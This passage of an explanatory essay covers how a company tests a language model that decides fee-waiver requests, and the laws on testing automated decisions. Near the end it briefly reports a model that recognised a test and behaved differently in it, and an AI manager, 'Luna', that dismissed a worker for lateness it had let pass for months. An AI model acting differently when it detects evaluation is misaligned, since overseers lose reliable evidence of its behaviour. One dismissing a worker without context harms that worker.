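The model makes 39 mistakes and the clerks 47, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They get only nine of the same letters wrong, which gives an error consistency (κ) of 0.16, compared with 0.40 between two clerks. The company's existing checks are least likely to catch the mistakes that only the model makes, so it reads those 30 letters and finds no serious mistakes.

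The next test uses minimal pairs. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the surname, alters 4 of 200 decisions. Sending an identical letter twice alters 3 of 200, so the irrelevant details seem to have little effect. The model misses 2 of 200 relevant changes, which is within the limit of 4 that the company had set.

Two readers also check the reasons the model gives for 100 correct decisions on unusual letters. In six, the model mentions that the customer has been with the company for many years, which the policy does not count. A stated reason may not have produced the decision, so staff delete that detail from the six letters and send them to the model again. Two of the decisions change from waiver to refusal. The company adds a line to the prompt stating that how long someone has been a customer is irrelevant. Because this changes the system, the company repeats the tests with new letters,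 and the model passes.

### The shadow trial

In the shadow trial, the clerks decide real requests as usual while the company records what the model would have done. The trial runs for four weeks and covers 15,000 requests.

The model and the clerks disagree on 900 requests. For each one, a reviewer reads the file and both decisions, which are shown in random order and in the same format so that the reviewer doesn't know which is the model's. A reviewer who knew might be harsher on the model or defer to it. The reviewers find the model wrong in 300 cases and the clerk wrong in 480, and accept either decision in the other 120.

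They also check a random 600 of the 14,100 requests on which the model and clerk agree, because both can be wrong. They find six mistakes, or 1 per cent, which suggests about 141 in all. Adding these brings the model's total to about 441 mistakes (2.9 per cent) and the clerks' to about 621 (4.1 per cent). The estimate of 141 is rough, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 300, but it adds equally to both totals. Where the model and clerk disagree, the model makes 300 mistakes and the clerks 480, a gap too large to be due to chance.

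On average, then, the model is better than the clerks, but the trial results still rule out the hand-over. Eight of the model's 300 mistakes are serious. In seven of those, the account holder is alive but cannot visit a branch, and the model tells him to come in and sign. The trial included 31 such customers, and the clerks made this mistake with only one of them. At 200,000 requests a year, the model would send the same impossible demand to about 93 households.

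The earlier tests missed this because their letters stated the problem in the text. In the seven real cases, the crucial fact was in a scanned hospital letter or an earlier email, and the model decided without using it. A clerk opening the same file would have wondered why somebody else was writing.

A shadow trial also cannot show how the model would respond when a customer argues with its refusal, because customers in the trial are replying to the clerk's letter. To test that, the company would have to let the model decide a small number of real cases, with a person reading each exchange.

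### Which cases go to a person

A simple program should choose which cases go to a clerk, using something it can check reliably. Telling the model to pass on unusual requests would not have helped here, because it had missed the fact that made them unusual. All seven wrong decisions were refusals for lack of a signature, so the company lets the model grant waivers but sends every refusal of that kind, about 10,000 a year, to a clerk. The eighth serious mistake revealed a balance to a customer's former husband, so the company now leaves balances out of the letters.

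It then runs a second shadow trial on new requests, this time with the clerks' review included. It based the new arrangement on the first trial's results, so reusing those requests would not test the arrangement independently.

### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

The arrangement works only if the clerks read the files. About 93 of the 10,000 refusals they receive will be wrong, so a clerk who approves every refusal without reading the file will finish sooner and still be right about 99 per cent of the time.

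Good evidence shows that people tend to defer to a computer's suggestion, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 82 per cent to less than 50 per cent. Experience reduced the problem without removing it, though reading a scan is different from reading a letter.

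People in the study of phone permissions also often changed their minds to agree with the model's decision after seeing its reasons, though those reasons may have been good. Neither study measures how often a trained clerk would overlook a wrong refusal.

The company can measure that itself by planting invented requests with wrong refusals among the real ones. Suppose it plants 100 and the clerks correct 55. At that rate, about 42 of the 93 households would still receive the impossible demand. The share of refusals that clerks overturn is less informative, because a low figure could mean that the model makes few wrong refusals or that the clerks aren't reading them.

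A better arrangement is for the clerk to decide before seeing the model's decision. If clerks then made the mistake as rarely as in the trial, about once in 31 cases, only three households would be affected. At five minutes a letter, clerks would spend about 830 hours a year on this, roughly half a full-time job. The model would save no work on these requests, but it would still handle the other 190,000 or so, apart from those about old fees.

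Under the British regulator's draft guidance, those other decisions would remain solely automated even if a supervisor read a sample of them.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose reviewers in the second trial check 300 decisions, drawn at random, and find no serious mistake. The true rate may still be above zero. If the model makes a serious mistake with probability *p* on each request, and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce a clean result at least one time in twenty satisfies

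(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95 per cent upper bound, and statisticians call the shortcut the *rule of three*.

| Independent cases with no serious mistake | Upper bound | Mistakes this allows in 200,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

The bound is an upper limit on the rate of serious mistakes, not an estimate of it. The model may make none, but 300 cases without a serious mistake are too few to distinguish it from a model that makes nearly 2,000 a year. Reaching the last row of the table would mean checking every request for about eight weeks. A single mistake raises the bound from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, so one mistake in 300 cases gives a bound of about 1.6 per cent.

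The rule also applies to the 14,100 requests in the first trial on which the model and the clerks agreed. Reviewers checked 600 of them and found no serious mistake, but the rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 0.5 per cent, or about 70 in all 14,100. The uncertainty is greater for rare kinds of request. One request in every 10,000 involves a coma, so the company receives 20 a year. Even if the model handled all 20 correctly, its failure rate on such requests could be as high as 14 per cent. Writing test cases is the only practical way to get more examples of rare requests.

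### Reworded copies

If the company reached 300 cases by having a model reword each of 30 stories ten times, it would learn little more than it would from one version of each story. The model being tested will probably pass all ten versions of the coma story if it understands comas, and fail all ten if it doesn't.

Survey statisticians have a standard adjustment for this. If each story has *m* versions, and ρ is the correlation between the model's results on two versions of the same story, the *n* letters are worth roughly

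*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. When ρ is 0, all 300 count. When it is 0.5, they are worth about 55, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 5.5. When it is 1, they are worth 30, and the bound is about 10 per cent. The company cannot estimate ρ from a test that produced no failures, so the cautious course is to count stories, not letters. Rewording is still useful for checking whether the wording affects a decision, which is a different question from how often the model fails.

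### When the result expires

The upper bound holds only for the system that the company tested and for requests like those in the test. A new version of the model may fail on letters that the old one handled, even if it is better overall. A change to the instructions can matter as much, as it did with the car-wash problem. The company should keep using the same version, if its supplier allows this, and repeat at least the tests with minimal pairs and unusual letters after any change to the model or instructions.

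The requests can change too. If a large bank fails, thousands of customers may write about frozen accounts in the same week. If word spreads online that a certain phrase gets a fee cancelled, people who don't qualify will start using it. The company would not learn of either change from last year's test, so it needs to keep checking a random sample of decisions after the hand-over.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that a department must verify compliance again if it upgrades a system's analytical capabilities, applies it to a different group of clients or uses it for another service. The department does not have to do so after routine maintenance, or after retraining that leaves the system's functioning largely the same. The retraining exemption is difficult to apply to a language model, because nobody knows how much a retrained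 model has changed until they test it.

A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, as one did when it ran a simulated vending business. A shadow trial reduces this risk because the letters are real and arrive in the usual way, but some risk remains if the model can detect that its decisions never reach the accounts.

### Legal duties to test

The closest legal counterpart to the company's plan is Article 9 of the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must test a high-risk system before putting it into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. They must look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also consider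 whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. The article does not set the thresholds, so a provider could set one for overall accuracy and never count impossible demands separately.

These duties do not yet apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the rules on high-risk systems. According to the business federation FEDIL, the rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The high-risk list also includes critical infrastructure, but a model that waives late fees would probably fall outside that category because it does not run the electricity supply.

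Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, gives people rights after a decision, such as human review, but does not require anyone to test a system against set limits beforehand. A company cannot avoid the article simply by adding a person who follows the computer's output. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 remains in force, though the law firm Freshfields reported in July 2026 that the EU was still negotiating a separate package on data and cybersecurity, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027.

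The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments but does not apply to private companies. The version in force before the government amended it on 24 June 2025 required departments to prepare tests for unintended bias before launch. It also sorted decisions into four levels by their likely impact. A system could decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a person had to make the final decision at the upper two. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding tests for accuracy and a record of every time a person overrides the system. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger testing and monitoring among the amended directive's improvements.

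A private electricity company in Quebec would be subject to a provincial law instead. According to the law firm Blakes (2026), the law's rules on decisions made exclusively by automated processing do not require the decision to be significant, so they could cover a fifteen-pound fee as well as a mortgage. The company would have to tell the customer that the decision was automated, explain the main factors behind it if she asked, and let her put her case to a person who could review the decision.

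The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes. Agencies must also assess the AI's impact, monitor it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal decisions. They had a year to comply, though their AI officers can waive individual requirements.

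Governor Newsom signed California's new law on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer who "primarily" relies on one must have a person corroborate the decision, using the system's own data or other information such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The statute does not define "primarily relies", according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. The law is narrower than a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors.

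The California law does not require the system to be tested in advance, and corroborating a decision afterwards may not supply the judgement the system lacked. When the AI manager Luna dismissed a shop worker for lateness, a reviewer could have confirmed the lateness from the records. The records would not show that Luna had let the lateness pass for months, or whether anyone had asked the worker why he was late. A conscientious reviewer might find this out by interviewing witnesses, which the law allows but does not require.

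None of these rules requires common sense, though between them they call for accuracy, consistency, fairness, explanation and human review. The Canadian guide comes closest, because it notes that people usually apply rules "with reasoning and an understanding of the context", and uses this to help define which systems the directive covers. It does not tell departments to test whether a system has that understanding. A company could test for it within Article 9 by including impossible demands among its metrics, with a separate threshold for customers who cannot act for themselves.
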